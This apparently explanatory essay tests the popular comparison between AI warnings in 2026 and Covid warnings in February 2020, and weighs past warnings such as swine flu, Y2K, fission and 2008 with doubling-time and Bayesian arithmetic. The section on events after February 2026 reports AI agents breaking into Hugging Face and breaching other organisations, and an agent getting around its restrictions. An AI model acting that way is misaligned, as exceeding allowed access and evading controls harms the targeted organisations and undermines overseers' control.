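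The official record partly supports him. The WHO committee that split on 23 January wanted more information before sounding an alarm, which is the habit he describes. The long-standing advice against masks is another example, which he traces to a medical tradition of treating anything without good trials as if it didn't work. But Messonnier did just what he asks of experts. She told reporters that spread in the United States could turn out mild or very severe, that nobody yet knew which, and that people should prepare anyway. WHO had for weeks been urging governments to prepare. These officials acted sensibly under uncertainty, but too few of the people they addressed followed their advice.

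Alexander leaves out failures that had nothing to do with prediction or attitudes to risk. The CDC wanted a working test but couldn't supply one quickly, and without it nobody could see how far the virus had spread. He also dates the fall in share prices too late, describing a mild dip on 20 February and a real collapse only in mid-March. The market had already dropped 7% in a week by the time Falkovich published his post, and investors, though slow, reacted sooner than most governments.

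His argument is weakest on the people who got it right. He suggests that they didn't necessarily think a pandemic more likely than the experts did, but reacted better to the same odds. This fits Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, who wrote on 6 February that the virus probably wouldn't become a "nightmare pandemic" but that nobody should tell people not to worry, then advised readers on what to buy. It doesn't fit Falkovich, because a person who sells shares over a virus usually believes that the market has underestimated it, whereas buying beans makes sense even at a 10% chance of a pandemic. Nobody collected the early warners' probabilities at the time, so there is no way to know which of the two was more typical.

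Alexander also says that only one of eight people listed as having warned early, the scientist Greg Cochran, had relevant expertise. But the list mixes outsiders, such as the investors Balaji Srinivasan and Paul Graham, with people who knew the field, such as Nicholas Christakis, a physician who studies how diseases spread through social networks, and Bill Gates, whose foundation had worked on infectious disease for two decades.

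### How the early warners did later

Nobody seems to have counted how many of the people who warned early were also right about what came next. Such a count would need a list of people drawn up in February, but the existing lists were made in March and April by people looking back for those who had been right. Other technology leaders were badly wrong. Elon Musk, for example, tweeted on 6 March that the coronavirus panic was "dumb", and on 19 March that the United States would probably have close to no new cases by the end of April.

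Some of the early warners' numbers were poor. Falkovich wrote that Chinese cases had grown by 60% a day to reach 17,000 on 2 February, but growth to that total from the 41 cases WHO reported on 14 January was about 37% a day. He also called the virus 20 times as deadly as flu, using a fatality rate of 2%. By the estimates that Recchia and colleagues used, the virus killed about 1.2% of the people it infected in Britain and under 0.5% worldwide. He worried about supply chains too, but a reader later pointed out in a comment that they were holding up well. Piper, by contrast, underestimated the deaths. She thought they might climb into the tens of thousands if containment failed, but the official worldwide toll was about 1.8 million by the end of 2020.

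Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist who called preparation a civic duty in February, was later among the first prominent writers to recommend masks, which the CDC itself did in April. But in 2014 she had given a similar warning about Ebola, quoting a CDC projection of a million cases by the end of that year, and there were only about 30,000. Alexander doesn't count this against her, because she had said only that it might happen, and because warnings like hers may have helped to contain the outbreak. This is fair to Tufekci, but by the same reasoning no outcome could count against her. A warning deserves credit for foresight only if it comes with a probability, or at least a statement of what would show it to be wrong.

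Alexander rates his own early response as only a "solid B-", but he did give probabilities for later stages. Astral Codex Ten's *2020 Predictions* reproduces the forecasts he made in April for the end of the year. He gave an 80% chance that the United States would have the highest official death toll of any country, which it did. He gave a 50% chance that at least 10,000 people in a rich country would receive an approved vaccine, which happened in December, and a 70% chance that China's official case count would reach 100,000, which it didn't. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, two other bloggers, Bucky and thezvi, answered the same questions so that all three could compare results, though thezvi had seen Alexander's answers first.

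## Does the comparison of AI with February 2020 hold?

The comparison holds in one respect, since people can overlook something that keeps doubling while it is still small. It fails on speed, because AI takes months to double and the virus took days, and on cause, because a virus spreads whether or not anyone wants it to. Events in 2026 have supported some warnings about AI, but so far not the one about jobs that made the comparison famous.

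### How the comparison spread

In March 2023 the columnist Ezra Klein wrote that AI reminded him of the weeks before the lockdowns, when anyone who told their family to stock up on toilet paper "sounded like a loon". *The Difficulty of Living in Exponential Time*, a post on the blog kottke.org, quotes the passage. Klein worried most that societies would not get the time they need to deliberate, though he allowed that developers might stop making progress, as Friendly Letter's *Ezra Klein on AI* shows. In an interview with Dario Amodei, transcribed in Neoskeptics' *KleinAmpdei Transcript Truncated*, Klein used the example of coronavirus cases doubling every three days to show how people misjudge exponential growth.

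PPC Land reports that in September 2025 the Anthropic researcher Julian Schrittwieser also likened talk of an AI bubble to early reactions to Covid. He wrote that the trend had made the pandemic's timing and scale "obvious" long before politicians and journalists caught up. His claim relies on hindsight, because superforecasters and disease modellers knew the trend and still forecast too few cases. By early 2026 the comparison was common enough to joke about. Vox quotes the writer Andy Masley, who posted that he knew everyone was saying it felt like February 2020, "but it is feeling a lot like February 2020".

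Matt Shumer posted his 4,783-word essay "Something Big Is Happening" on X on 10 February 2026. He runs OthersideAI, which makes the writing assistant HyperWrite. According to *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn’t Trying to Scare You* (2026), X had counted 73 million views by the morning of 12 February, though such counts aren't always reliable. A day later the count was over 80 million, according to @IT's *「今は嵐の前の静けさ」AI開発者が放つ警告*, but far fewer people will have read the whole essay.

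### What the essay argues

Shumer (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, a shorter version for Fortune, writes that he now describes an app in plain English, leaves his computer for four hours, and comes back to finished work that needs no corrections. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. In February 2020 a few people saw something coming that most people dismissed, and about three weeks later everyone's life had changed.
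2. AI is improving faster and faster, partly because each model helps to build the next.
3. The newest models have already taken over the technical part of his own job.
4. They will do the same to law, finance, medicine and other work on a screen, probably within one to five years.
5. Most people haven't noticed, because they have only tried old or free versions.

He concludes that people outside the industry are now where they were in February 2020, and should start preparing.

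His evidence for the second premise is mixed. Business Today's *If your job happens on a screen, AI is coming* reports that he quoted OpenAI's description of GPT-5.3-Codex as "instrumental in creating itself". He also cited METR's time horizons. According to @IT's summary, he wrote that the length of tasks models could complete had grown from about ten minutes to nearly five hours in a year, and was doubling every seven months. Those figures are inconsistent, because that much growth in a year takes almost five doublings, or one every two and a half months. The ten-minute figure is wrong, since the best model's time horizon was already about an hour in March 2025.

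His argument is weaker when he extends it from his own job to everyone else's. The columnist Parmy Olson, writing in TribLive, calls the essay more testimony than evidence, since it doesn't measure how many white-collar workers are about to lose their jobs. She also mentions that some critics accuse him of having exaggerated in the past.

The wording also changed between versions. The original, which Twyman reposted in *Something Big Is Happening For Sure*, says "less" is more likely than the industry's estimate of one to five years. In Fortune, Shumer wrote only that he saw "more disruption, and soon", which is much harder to prove wrong.

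The pandemic comparison adds little to this argument. Without it, Shumer would still claim that accountants are about to go through what programmers have just been through. The comparison mainly lets him answer readers who think he sounds overblown by pointing out that warnings about the virus did too, although most false alarms also sound overblown.

### An S-shaped curve, a hype cycle and a harmful scare

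Many readers in the industry were grateful for Shumer's essay. One blogger said it was the post he wanted to send to his own friends (ma.tt, 2026). Others called it delusional or a disguised advertisement, according to Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?*. Several critics disputed the comparison with February 2020.

Coogan, in *AI Is Not Covid*, points out that infections can't grow exponentially for long, because the virus runs out of people. They follow a logistic curve, which one can write as

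dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here N is the number of people infected so far, r is the initial growth rate, and K is the ceiling. He is right about the curve, but that is a weak objection to an early warning. While N is far below K, the term in brackets is almost 1, so growth is nearly exponential. China had reported about 17,000 cases by 2 February 2020. Coogan puts the eventual number of reported infections at around a billion, so there were almost 16 doublings to go. Someone who knew in February that the curve would eventually flatten would still have been badly surprised in March.

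Coogan's second argument is better. Anyone could catch Covid, so it made sense to warn everyone, but better coding agents matter much more to some people than to others. He imagines telling his friends about AI. The surgeon might get a cheaper booking system, and the teacher might have more distracted pupils, but neither has a reason to change their plans this month. A reader commented that AI is "reverse COVID" because people who work with their hands and face to face are the safest. Coogan still agrees with Shumer that people in technology should talk to their friends about AI.

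In *A.I.'s pandemic moment*, Read treats the essay as the peak of the third hype cycle since ChatGPT. The first cycle ended in a backlash and the second with the disappointing release of GPT-5, and he expected this one to bottom out in late 2026 or early 2027. He finds a pandemic a better comparison than a machine suddenly waking up, because a pandemic is a drawn-out process that people have lived through. But he thinks deindustrialisation and the internet are better precedents still, because both took decades, changed politics and social life more than they changed economic statistics, and never reached a day when everyone had to admit who had been right.

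Read's precedents may turn out to be good ones, but his view that talk of existential danger was fading has not held up. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that a warning from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, had reached more than 100 million accounts on X. In October, the writer Eli Pariser attended The Curve, a conference in Berkeley of a few hundred AI researchers, executives and activists. His *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) describes "fear and dread bordering on panic" beneath a cheerful surface. That fear doesn't look like excitement giving way to habit, though it isn't evidence that AI is dangerous.

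Chilson and Frazier (2026) object to how frightening Shumer's essay is in a reply with almost the same title, *Something big is happening in AI*. Both work with the Abundance Institute and favour laws that limit how far governments can restrict the use of AI. They argue that opening with a pandemic that killed millions was bound to frighten people, that frightened voters push legislators to restrict AI, and that people then miss the benefits. One of their examples is a father who used Google's Gemini to research his son's illness and find the right specialists. They also see a contradiction between Shumer's claim that a few people are shaping the future and his demonstration that anyone can build an app.

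A few companies can decide which models exist while millions of people decide how to use them, so there's no contradiction. Chilson and Frazier also exaggerate when they say he recommends panicked behaviour. He advises people to subscribe to a good model, practise for an hour a day, build up savings and be careful with debt. The harm done by fear is a reason to choose words carefully, but it has no bearing on whether the forecast is true.

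They do find a weakness in the comparison when they say that people's behaviour in 2020 wasn't well suited even to a pandemic. Shumer assumes readers remember Covid as a danger people took seriously too late. Those who remember the response as an overreaction draw the opposite lesson. In September, The Patriot Post's *AI Panic and COVID* (2026) used the same comparison to call for "a pause on the AI panic".

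### Shumer's reply, and a better argument

Shumer responded within days that he hadn't meant to scare anyone. He wrote that people deserve to know "even if there's a small chance" that things go as he expects, and that a strange new world might not arrive (Hindustan Times' *CEO Matt Shumer defends his chilling essay on AI*). TBPN Digest's *Matt Shumer on his 50M-view AI essay* (2026) reports that he wrote the essay for his parents. In the same interview, he said AI's effects depend on a person's role and on how fast companies deploy it, so junior lawyers might suffer while partners do well.

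He had claimed much more in the essay, where he wrote that people in technology were "not making predictions" but reporting what had already happened to them. Claiming only a small chance of disruption is easier to defend, because small precautions can be worth taking against an unlikely disaster.

The best version of the comparison is even more modest: the fact that AI hasn't yet changed much is weak evidence that it won't. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the habit of repeatedly underestimating AI progress "exponential blindness". Suppose AI has to improve about 1,000-fold on some measure before it can replace a team of accountants. That takes ten doublings. After five of them, half the time has passed, but the measure has reached only 3% of the level it needs. An accountant who checks at that point will see a tool nowhere near able to do her job.

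That claim doesn't depend on AI causing a disaster, or on change arriving within three weeks. But it doesn't show that the doublings will continue, or how many more it would take before AI affects the accountants. It also can't fully explain why the public expects slow progress, because LEAP's public respondents expected even less progress than a straight line would give.

### Growth that somebody has to pay for

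An infected person passes the virus on without deciding to, whereas AI capability doubles only if companies keep buying chips, building data centres and training new models. Pavón makes a similar point about adoption in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*. AI has to get past procurement departments, regulators and liability rules, while the virus was "indifferent to human institutions". He goes too far in adding that nobody needed a long essay to believe in Covid, since quite a few people did in February 2020.

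This difference makes AI easier to stop than the pandemic was. Shumer himself says that a few hundred researchers at a handful of companies are shaping the future, whereas governments in 2020 had to change the behaviour of billions of people. But no company wants to stop while its rivals carry on, so AI's growth is less voluntary than it looks.

AI could also come to resemble a virus more closely if models did most of the work of improving themselves. Weeks, in *Fact checking AI claims*, replies to Shumer that OpenAI's model only helped people with particular tasks, such as debugging, which is not self-improvement. That seems right for the models of February. Cyberattacks are already a closer match, because malicious software can copy itself between computers. After an attack on a British government department in November, the Cambridge professor Neil Lawrence warned that AI-enabled attacks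 might lead to something "potentially as dramatic as Covid", according to Savage Minds' *The Digital Pandemic*, a hostile commentary. Lawrence's comparison is different from Shumer's and fits better with how a virus spreads.

### Three weeks or 28 months

A quantity with doubling time d grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in time t. Confirmed US cases doubled about every 3.4 days in late March 2020, so three days is a round figure for the virus's doubling time.

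The time horizons METR measures for AI models have recently doubled about every four months, compared with about every seven months over the longer run. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) mentions a doubling time as low as three months for models released after 2024.

| Doubling time | Growth in three weeks | Time needed to grow 128-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days (the virus) | 128-fold | 3 weeks |
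| 3 months | 17% | 21 months |
| 4 months | 13% | 28 months |
| 7 months | 7% | 49 months |

At four months per doubling, AI grows about 40 times more slowly than the virus did. Counting from Shumer's essay, the equivalent of his "three weeks" ends in June 2028. That is within his forecast of one to five years, so the forecast doesn't depend on the three weeks, but the comparison with the pandemic makes his essay sound more urgent than its dates imply.

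Slower growth leaves more time to react. A government that hesitated for three weeks in March 2020 could face 128 times as many cases, while a three-week delay with AI means facing models with time horizons about 13% longer. Klein's worry still applies because laws take longer than three weeks to pass. A parliament that needs two years to pass one would be regulating models with time horizons 64 times as long as when it started.

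But slow growth is also easier to miss. Nobody would notice a 13% rise in three weeks, and METR's estimates for a single model are far too uncertain to detect one. In 2020, anyone who started following the case numbers could see alarming growth within days. AI may never show such alarming growth within a week, even if the doublings continue for years.

Most jobs should change more slowly than the models improve. Weeks reports that Morgan Stanley took two years to move an AI assistant for its financial advisers from pilot to full use, and that electricity took 50 years to transform manufacturing. Sceptics quoted in Il Sole 24 Ore's *'Something big is happening on Ai, like Covid'. The post goes viral* also thought the comparison overstates the speed of change, especially in heavily regulated fields such as finance and healthcare.

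### Counting infections and timing tasks

Both trends are hard to measure, but for different reasons. In early 2020, American laboratories missed most infections. But an infection is clearly defined, and researchers could roughly estimate deaths by multiplying an estimate of infections by a fatality rate of around 1%.

Nobody has a similar conversion for AI that would show how many jobs are lost when the best model's time horizon goes from 12 hours to 24. The number might stay close to zero for years and then jump. Weeks cites a survey of chief executives by the accounting firm PwC in which 56% said their companies had seen no return from AI, even though the models had improved enormously. Shumer's warning is about employment, but the best data in his argument is about capability.

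Companies can also raise a model's score without making the model more useful. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the topics of METR's tasks are public, so a developer could train a model on similar tasks, perhaps without meaning to. Covid case counts had many errors, but this kind of training was not a source of them.

### Warnings from people who sell the product

Unlike the people who warned about Covid in February 2020, Shumer is helping to build what he warns about. His nearest equivalent in the pandemic would be a mask manufacturer, who might have known more than most people about what was coming and also stood to gain from saying so.

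Tim Rice of the Daily Wire, quoted by Mediaite, mocked Shumer as a man who sells AI tools telling everyone to buy AI tools. The criticism is only partly fair. In Fortune's version of the essay, Shumer recommends paying for Claude or ChatGPT and never tells readers to buy his own product, though he asks them to follow him on X. But he invests in AI companies, including Etched and AgentRelay, which would benefit if his readers believed him.

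The columnist Megan McArdle answered a different complaint, that AI had written much of the essay. If a machine's "word salad" could convince so many people, she argued, AI must be very disruptive. That would show that AI can help to write a popular post, not that it is close to replacing lawyers. Fortune's account of why warnings spread suggests that the essay's success may have owed more to the public mood than to its argument. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI, few people were angry about data centres. By February 2026 there was a public backlash that helped warnings spread.

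Some people who make the comparison don't build AI models. Klein is a journalist, and Nikola Jurkovic, who made the comparison in November 2026, works at METR, which tests models. Neither has the conflict of interest that comes with building them, though Jurkovic works among people who share his views.

### Beans, masks and a $20 subscription

In February 2020 people could protect themselves by buying food, wearing a mask and staying at home. Staying at home also protected other people, because each infection avoided prevented further ones.

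Following Shumer's advice does the reverse, because AI will spread faster if millions of workers learn to automate their own jobs. He also presents the benefit as a head start that disappears "once everyone figures it out", whereas stored beans are still useful when the neighbours have some too. And he writes that AI is improving at whatever a worker might retrain for. If that is true, practising with it will help for a while at best.

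The advice might still be worth taking. An hour a day for six months is about 180 hours, which costs around $5,500 at $30 an hour plus $20 a month for the subscription. If someone's job has a 10% chance of serious disruption, the practice is worth the cost if it would save them more than $55,000 in lost earnings when that disruption happens. That is a lot to expect for most people and absurd for Coogan's surgeon, but it seems plausible for a young programmer, who may also enjoy the practice or get better at her present job. His other advice, to build up savings, is sensible for almost anyone.

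Jurkovic's advice is closer to that of 2020. According to *Worse than Covid?* (2026), he asked his family to store two weeks of food and water and to keep cash at home in case online banking fails. These preparations suit the danger he has in mind, an attack on banks or power grids that could come within a day, but they would not help an accountant whose job disappears.

### What would count as being wrong

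Someone who warned of a pandemic in mid-February 2020 knew within six weeks that they'd been right, because by the end of March nobody could reasonably say that the virus would stay small. Shumer's essay has no such test. He writes that the capability for massive disruption "could be here by the end of this year", that the next two to five years will be disorienting, and that AI is coming for "significant parts" of any job on a screen, but he doesn't name an unemployment rate. If most accountants in 2031 still have jobs but do them differently, both he and his critics could claim to have been right.

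In an open letter posted on X on Thanksgiving, Jurkovic put the chance that people won't be able to celebrate the holidays at the end of 2027 at about 20%. The letter had 809,000 views by the next day, according to Punjabi Jagran's *ਏਆਈ ਹੋ ਰਿਹਾ ਬੇਕਾਬੂ!* (2026). His estimate is more precise than anything in Shumer's essay, but if the holidays go ahead as usual, as is likely, that will be only weak evidence against it. A sceptic who gave the same disaster a 0.1% chance would have given normal holidays a 99.9% chance, compared with Jurkovic's 80%, so the result would favour the sceptic by only about 1.25 to 1.

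Warnings are also hard to judge once people have acted on them. A commenter on a Latent Space post argued that Covid cases levelled off because people took the warnings seriously, not because cases had hit a natural limit. The same dispute could arise over AI if companies slow down and no disaster follows. Some people would say the warnings were a false alarm, and others would say they prevented a disaster.

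### What happened after February 2026

Three weeks after Shumer's essay, nothing like a lockdown had begun. Later in February, share prices fell in response to a memo from the investment newsletter Citrini that called AI an "economic pandemic". According to Fortune (2026), the trading firm Citadel Securities replied that demand for software workers was rising, and mocked the memo's confidence given that economists can hardly forecast employment two months ahead. The fall in share prices shows that some investors were worried, but it isn't evidence that jobs were disappearing. By the autumn there was still little sign of mass unemployment.

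In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its agents had probably carried it out. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August and paused more training in September, after another agent got around its restrictions. It then shelved a model it had planned to release in October. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training.

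These incidents support the claim that AI models were becoming powerful quickly, and that people outside the industry had reason to pay attention. The pauses are better evidence than any essay, because the companies lost time and money by pausing. But the incidents do not support Shumer's main prediction, which was about jobs, because they involved security and control over the models. They fit Jurkovic's warning better, although he acknowledges that the damage so far has been mostly financial.

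The July attack also casts some doubt on the idea that insiders see things first, since OpenAI took longer to recognise what its own agents had done than the victim took to report the attack. The pauses show that AI differs from a virus because a company can stop training a model, at least for a while, though OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August.

Public opinion doesn't fit the comparison with February 2020 very well either. Worry about the coronavirus rose sharply within a month, but the share of Americans who think AI is developing too fast was nearly two thirds in both February and September 2026. Most people were already uneasy before Shumer's essay, and neither the essay nor the incidents seem to have changed that much. He may still be right that they underestimate what is coming, since LEAP's public respondents mostly expected slower progress than its experts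 did.

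## What do other warnings of emergency show?

A warning that came true can't show how far to trust the next one, because that also depends on how many similar warnings came to nothing. Covid-19 is a single case, and people remember it because the danger was real. Four older cases had mixed outcomes. The swine flu warning of 1976 was a false alarm, while some economists correctly warned of the financial crisis of 2008. The warnings about the year 2000 computer bug and about nuclear fission are still hard to classify. It can still make sense to act on a warning that is probably wrong, especially if people decide in advance what would make them stop.

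### Why one true warning proves so little

Suppose that 5% of candidate emergencies, such as new viruses or banking scares, turn out to be real. Warnings sound for 80% of the real ones and for 20% of the others. (These rates are invented.) Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the chance that a warning is right:

P(real | warning) = (0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20) ≈ 0.17

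In a hypothetical set of 1,000 candidate emergencies, 50 are real, and 40 of those set off a warning. Of the 950 that aren't real, 190 also set off a warning. So 40 of the 230 warnings are right, or about 17%.

If people remember all 40 correct warnings but only one in ten of the false ones, they will recall 40 warnings that came true and 19 that didn't, and conclude that about two thirds of warnings are right.

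Books about warnings can have the same bias. According to a 2017 review in Shelf Awareness, *Warnings*, by the security experts Richard Clarke and R.P. Eddy, presents seven case studies of past disasters that somebody had accurately predicted, then discusses future risks, including AI. Because all seven warnings were correct, the cases can show how people come to ignore good advice but not how often warnings turn out to be right.

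The answer depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, which is the share of unreal emergencies that set off a warning:

| False-alarm rate | Chance that a warning is right |
|---|---|
| 1% | 81% |
| 5% | 46% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 50% | 8% |
| 80% | 5% |

In the last row, warnings are as common for false emergencies as for real ones, so a warning doesn't change the chance that an emergency is real. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 20% to 10% raises the chance that an emergency is real, given a warning, from 17% to 30%. Warning of every real emergency, instead of 80% of them, would raise it only to 21%.

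A second warning with the same error rates would raise the chance from 17% to 46%, but only if the second person had reached the conclusion independently. Agreement between close colleagues would probably raise it much less.

Acting on warnings can be worthwhile even if only 17% of them are right. Suppose each precaution costs $1 million and prevents $10 million of harm if the emergency is real. Acting on all 230 warnings would cost $230 million and prevent $400 million of harm, even though 190 of the precautions would be useless. At this rate, precautions are worth their cost if each one prevents at least 5.75 times that amount of harm when the emergency is real. This calculation leaves out the risk that people may stop listening after enough false alarms, which is hard to put in dollars.

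### Four warnings with different outcomes

| Warning | Who gave it | Evidence | Response | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu, 1976 | US health officials and flu specialists | About a dozen cases and one death at an army camp | Vaccination of 40 million people | No pandemic |
| Year-2000 problem | Programmers | A known flaw in how computers stored dates | Repairs costing up to $500 billion | Few serious failures |
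| Fission, 1939 | Physicists, several of them refugees | Experiments with uranium | Very little for a year, then a huge American project | No German bomb, but an American one |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | Some economists who tracked debt | Flows of money and debt between parts of the economy | Little before the crisis | A severe recession |

The mix of outcomes is not evidence of how often warnings come true, since a different choice of cases would give a different mix. But the cases show how hard it would be to measure the false-alarm rate, because somebody would first have to decide which alarms were false.

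### Swine flu in 1976

In early 1976, during an outbreak of respiratory illness at Fort Dix, New Jersey, a sick army recruit went on an overnight hike and died. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *The Swine Flu Affair*, reconstructed what happened next at the request of the US health secretary. Blood tests suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught the virus from one another. But by March nobody had found it spreading between people anywhere else in the world.

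On 10 March 1976 a committee of experts advised the government to have vaccine made. Most members privately put the chance of a pandemic between about 2% and 20%, but none of them said so at the meeting because they thought such numbers were unscientific. Without the numbers, the warning became stronger as officials passed it up the government. David Sencer, the head of the CDC, wrote of a "strong possibility". Five days after the meeting, the health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget director of projections that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976".

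Acting was defensible even at low odds. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that some members may have had in mind a 2% chance of a pandemic and a separate 2% chance that it would be severe, or 1 in 2,500 overall. If a severe pandemic would have killed a million people, the expected number of deaths was still 400.

By October, when vaccination began, the case for it was much weaker, because a whole winter had passed in the southern hemisphere without an epidemic of swine flu. Yet the government had no rule for when to reconsider. In March Russell Alexander, a professor of public health, had asked what evidence about the disease would make officials store the vaccine instead of using it, but nobody answered him.

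The programme then led to two more warnings. When three elderly people with heart conditions died soon after their injections at a Pittsburgh clinic, nine states suspended vaccination. Laboratories found nothing wrong with the vaccine, and the CDC pointed out that some people in that age group die every day. A month later, an official in Minnesota reported one case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, in someone who had been vaccinated. The CDC doctor who took his call wasn't interested, but this warning was right. Vaccinated people seemed to be about 11 times as likely as others to develop the syndrome, but the risk was still only about 1 in 105,000, and the risk of dying from it 1 in 2 million. For 40 million people, that comes to roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths. The government stopped the programme on 16 December.

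Neustadt and Fineberg would have preferred to make the vaccine but start mass vaccination only after an agreed trigger, such as a second outbreak. CDC staff had rejected storing the vaccine because immunity takes two weeks to develop, and air travel could spread flu across the country in less time. Some critics of the programme said states could have planned and vaccinated within two months, which might have been too slow. Storage would have saved little money, since the vaccine made up $100 million of the planned $134 million. But a pandemic was always less likely than not, and without one, storage would have avoided the deaths from the side effect and much of the damage to the CDC's reputation.

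### The year-2000 problem

Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. *Were the Y2K Preparations in Vain?*, an article from soon after the date change, mentions a New York man who was charged a $91,000 late fee for a rented video. The computer had presumably calculated the fee for 100 years at about $2.50 a day.

Estimates of the worldwide cost of Y2K repairs run from $200 billion to $500 billion. Fox Business' *Y2K* gives two estimates for the United States: $100 billion from the Department of Commerce in 1999, and a later one of $134 billion from the research firm IDC. Very little went wrong after the repairs. *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2001) reports from a conference of programme managers that 80% of the failures were insignificant and 4% caused significant interruptions to services.

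A quiet New Year's Day can't show whether the money was well spent, because little would go wrong either if the repairs had averted a real danger or if there had never been much danger. The quiet was equally likely on both accounts, so it gave no reason to prefer one, and people mostly kept their earlier beliefs.

Countries that prepared less for Y2K offer a better test, because they should have suffered if the danger was real. Sceptics pointed to Italy and Paraguay, which spent little and seemed to do as well as the United States. Italy began its national programme only in January 1999, when a cabinet official admitted it was "a little late", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A tech-linked world faces 'Y2K'*. Cult Education Institute's *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse* reported that Paraguay's Y2K coordinator had expected enough disruption to force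 the government to declare martial law.

Italy was better prepared for Y2K than its government knew. Umpleby writes that the Italian coordinator had no office or staff for his first few months, and that when he began calling the main utilities, they told him they had already fixed the problem. Multinational companies had been working with their Italian suppliers for some time. Late starters also had an easier job, because earlier ones had published lists of vulnerable equipment. Poorer countries had fewer computers to fail, and Russian power stations could switch to manual operation. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) makes a similar case about developing countries and adds that people there were more used to coping when things broke.

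These explanations are plausible, but they come mostly from people who believed in the danger, and who gave them after the New Year had passed quietly. Many of the same experts had earlier expected trouble in Italy and Russia. Umpleby also concedes that fewer embedded systems (computers built into other machines) were vulnerable than people had feared. The comparison probably shows that the worst predictions were exaggerated and that some of the spending was unnecessary, but not that banks could have left their software alone.

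A fairer test would compare identical machines with and without repairs. Engineers could set a computer's clock forward to 2000 and see what broke, but people who warn about AI have no similar way to test the models of 2030.

### Nuclear fission in 1939

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had thought for years about a nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others. In December 1938 he gave up and wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent on the idea. A few weeks later he heard that German chemists had split uranium, and he worried at once that Germany might build a bomb.

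Szilard recalls in *The Intellectual Migration* that Enrico Fermi, the leading expert on neutrons, first dismissed the idea of a chain reaction as "Nuts!" Fermi explained that it was only a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it". Fermi thought caution meant playing the danger down, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the danger was real and preparing for it.

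Szilard borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium, and in March he and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons. He wanted to keep the result from Germany, but a French team published a similar one. Physics Today's *Scientists with a secret* says physicists took over a year to make their censorship fairly complete.

Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt on 2 August 1939. Roosevelt received it in October and set up a committee. An army officer told the committee that it usually takes two wars to find out whether a new weapon is any good. The committee promised $6,000, which arrived the following spring. By Szilard's account, no American experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium was under way between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940. This history comes from Szilard, who is the hero of his own account, but the dated letters in its footnotes support much of the chronology.

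The physicists were right that a bomb was possible, which the United States proved in 1945, but their fear that Germany would have one first was a false alarm. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* records Einstein's later remark that he would never have "lifted a finger" had he known that Germany would fail. The letter also helped to bring about the weapon it warned of. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017) credits it with leading to the Manhattan Project, the programme that built the American bomb. That seems to overstate the letter's effect a little, since its first result was only $6,000, though it did get the government involved.

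### The financial crisis of 2008

Some economists saw trouble coming before 2008. Bezemer (2009), in *No One Saw This Coming*, argues that accounting-based models helped people anticipate the crisis, while the equilibrium models that most official forecasters used did not. Accounting-based models track who owes money to whom, so they can show households or banks taking on debts that they can't keep servicing. In April 2007 the Levy Economics Institute, which uses this approach, forecast that growth in US output would slow "almost to zero" by 2008. *Why some economists could see the crisis coming* contrasts this forecast with a statement from later that year that a recession was "not a dominant risk".

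This is good evidence that the standard models left out something important. It's weaker evidence for trusting the next warning from an accounting model, which would also require knowing how often such models had warned of crises that never came. The forecast was also too mild, since output later shrank.

Other economists predicted a different crisis, in which foreign lenders, China above all, would stop financing American deficits and the dollar would collapse. These economists were famous and influential, so the profession did not ignore all warnings. Prospect's *How economists predicted the wrong financial crisis* (2018) calls the usual story that economists saw no crisis coming "only half true". The crisis they predicted never arrived, and the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Macroeconomics predicted the wrong crisis* argues that warnings about it distracted people from the real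 one.

It is hard to score an economist who expected a dollar collapse when a different crisis came. Someone who had said only that "a crisis is coming" would look better than someone who had given reasons, because the vague prediction came true. Shumer's warning that something big is happening in AI is also hard to score because it is vague.

### Rules for judging a warning

Clarke and Eddy try to identify which warnings deserve attention. In an interview with Big Think, Clarke suggested examining the person who gives the warning, the person who has to decide, the issue itself, and the critics. At an event covered by MIT News, he said that people with a good warning ask other experts to prove their data wrong, and the experts can't. He also described a "first occurrence syndrome", in which people ignore a danger because it has never happened before.

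The swine flu case is a hard test for these rules. Edwin Kilbourne was one of the most respected flu specialists in the United States, and he thought a pandemic very likely. On the day the CDC identified the Fort Dix virus, the New York Times printed his argument that pandemics come every 11 years, citing those of 1946, 1957 and 1968. Nobody could have proved him wrong in March 1976, but that wasn't much of a reason to believe a forecast based on three data points. He would have done well on Clarke's test, but there was no pandemic.

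Officials in 1976 overrated the danger of swine flu because it was familiar, and several of them had family stories about the 1918 flu. AI is closer to Clarke's description of a danger ignored because it is new, since no AI model has yet caused mass unemployment or a disaster on the scale of a pandemic. The lack of a precedent is a bad reason to dismiss the danger, but it doesn't make the danger any more likely.

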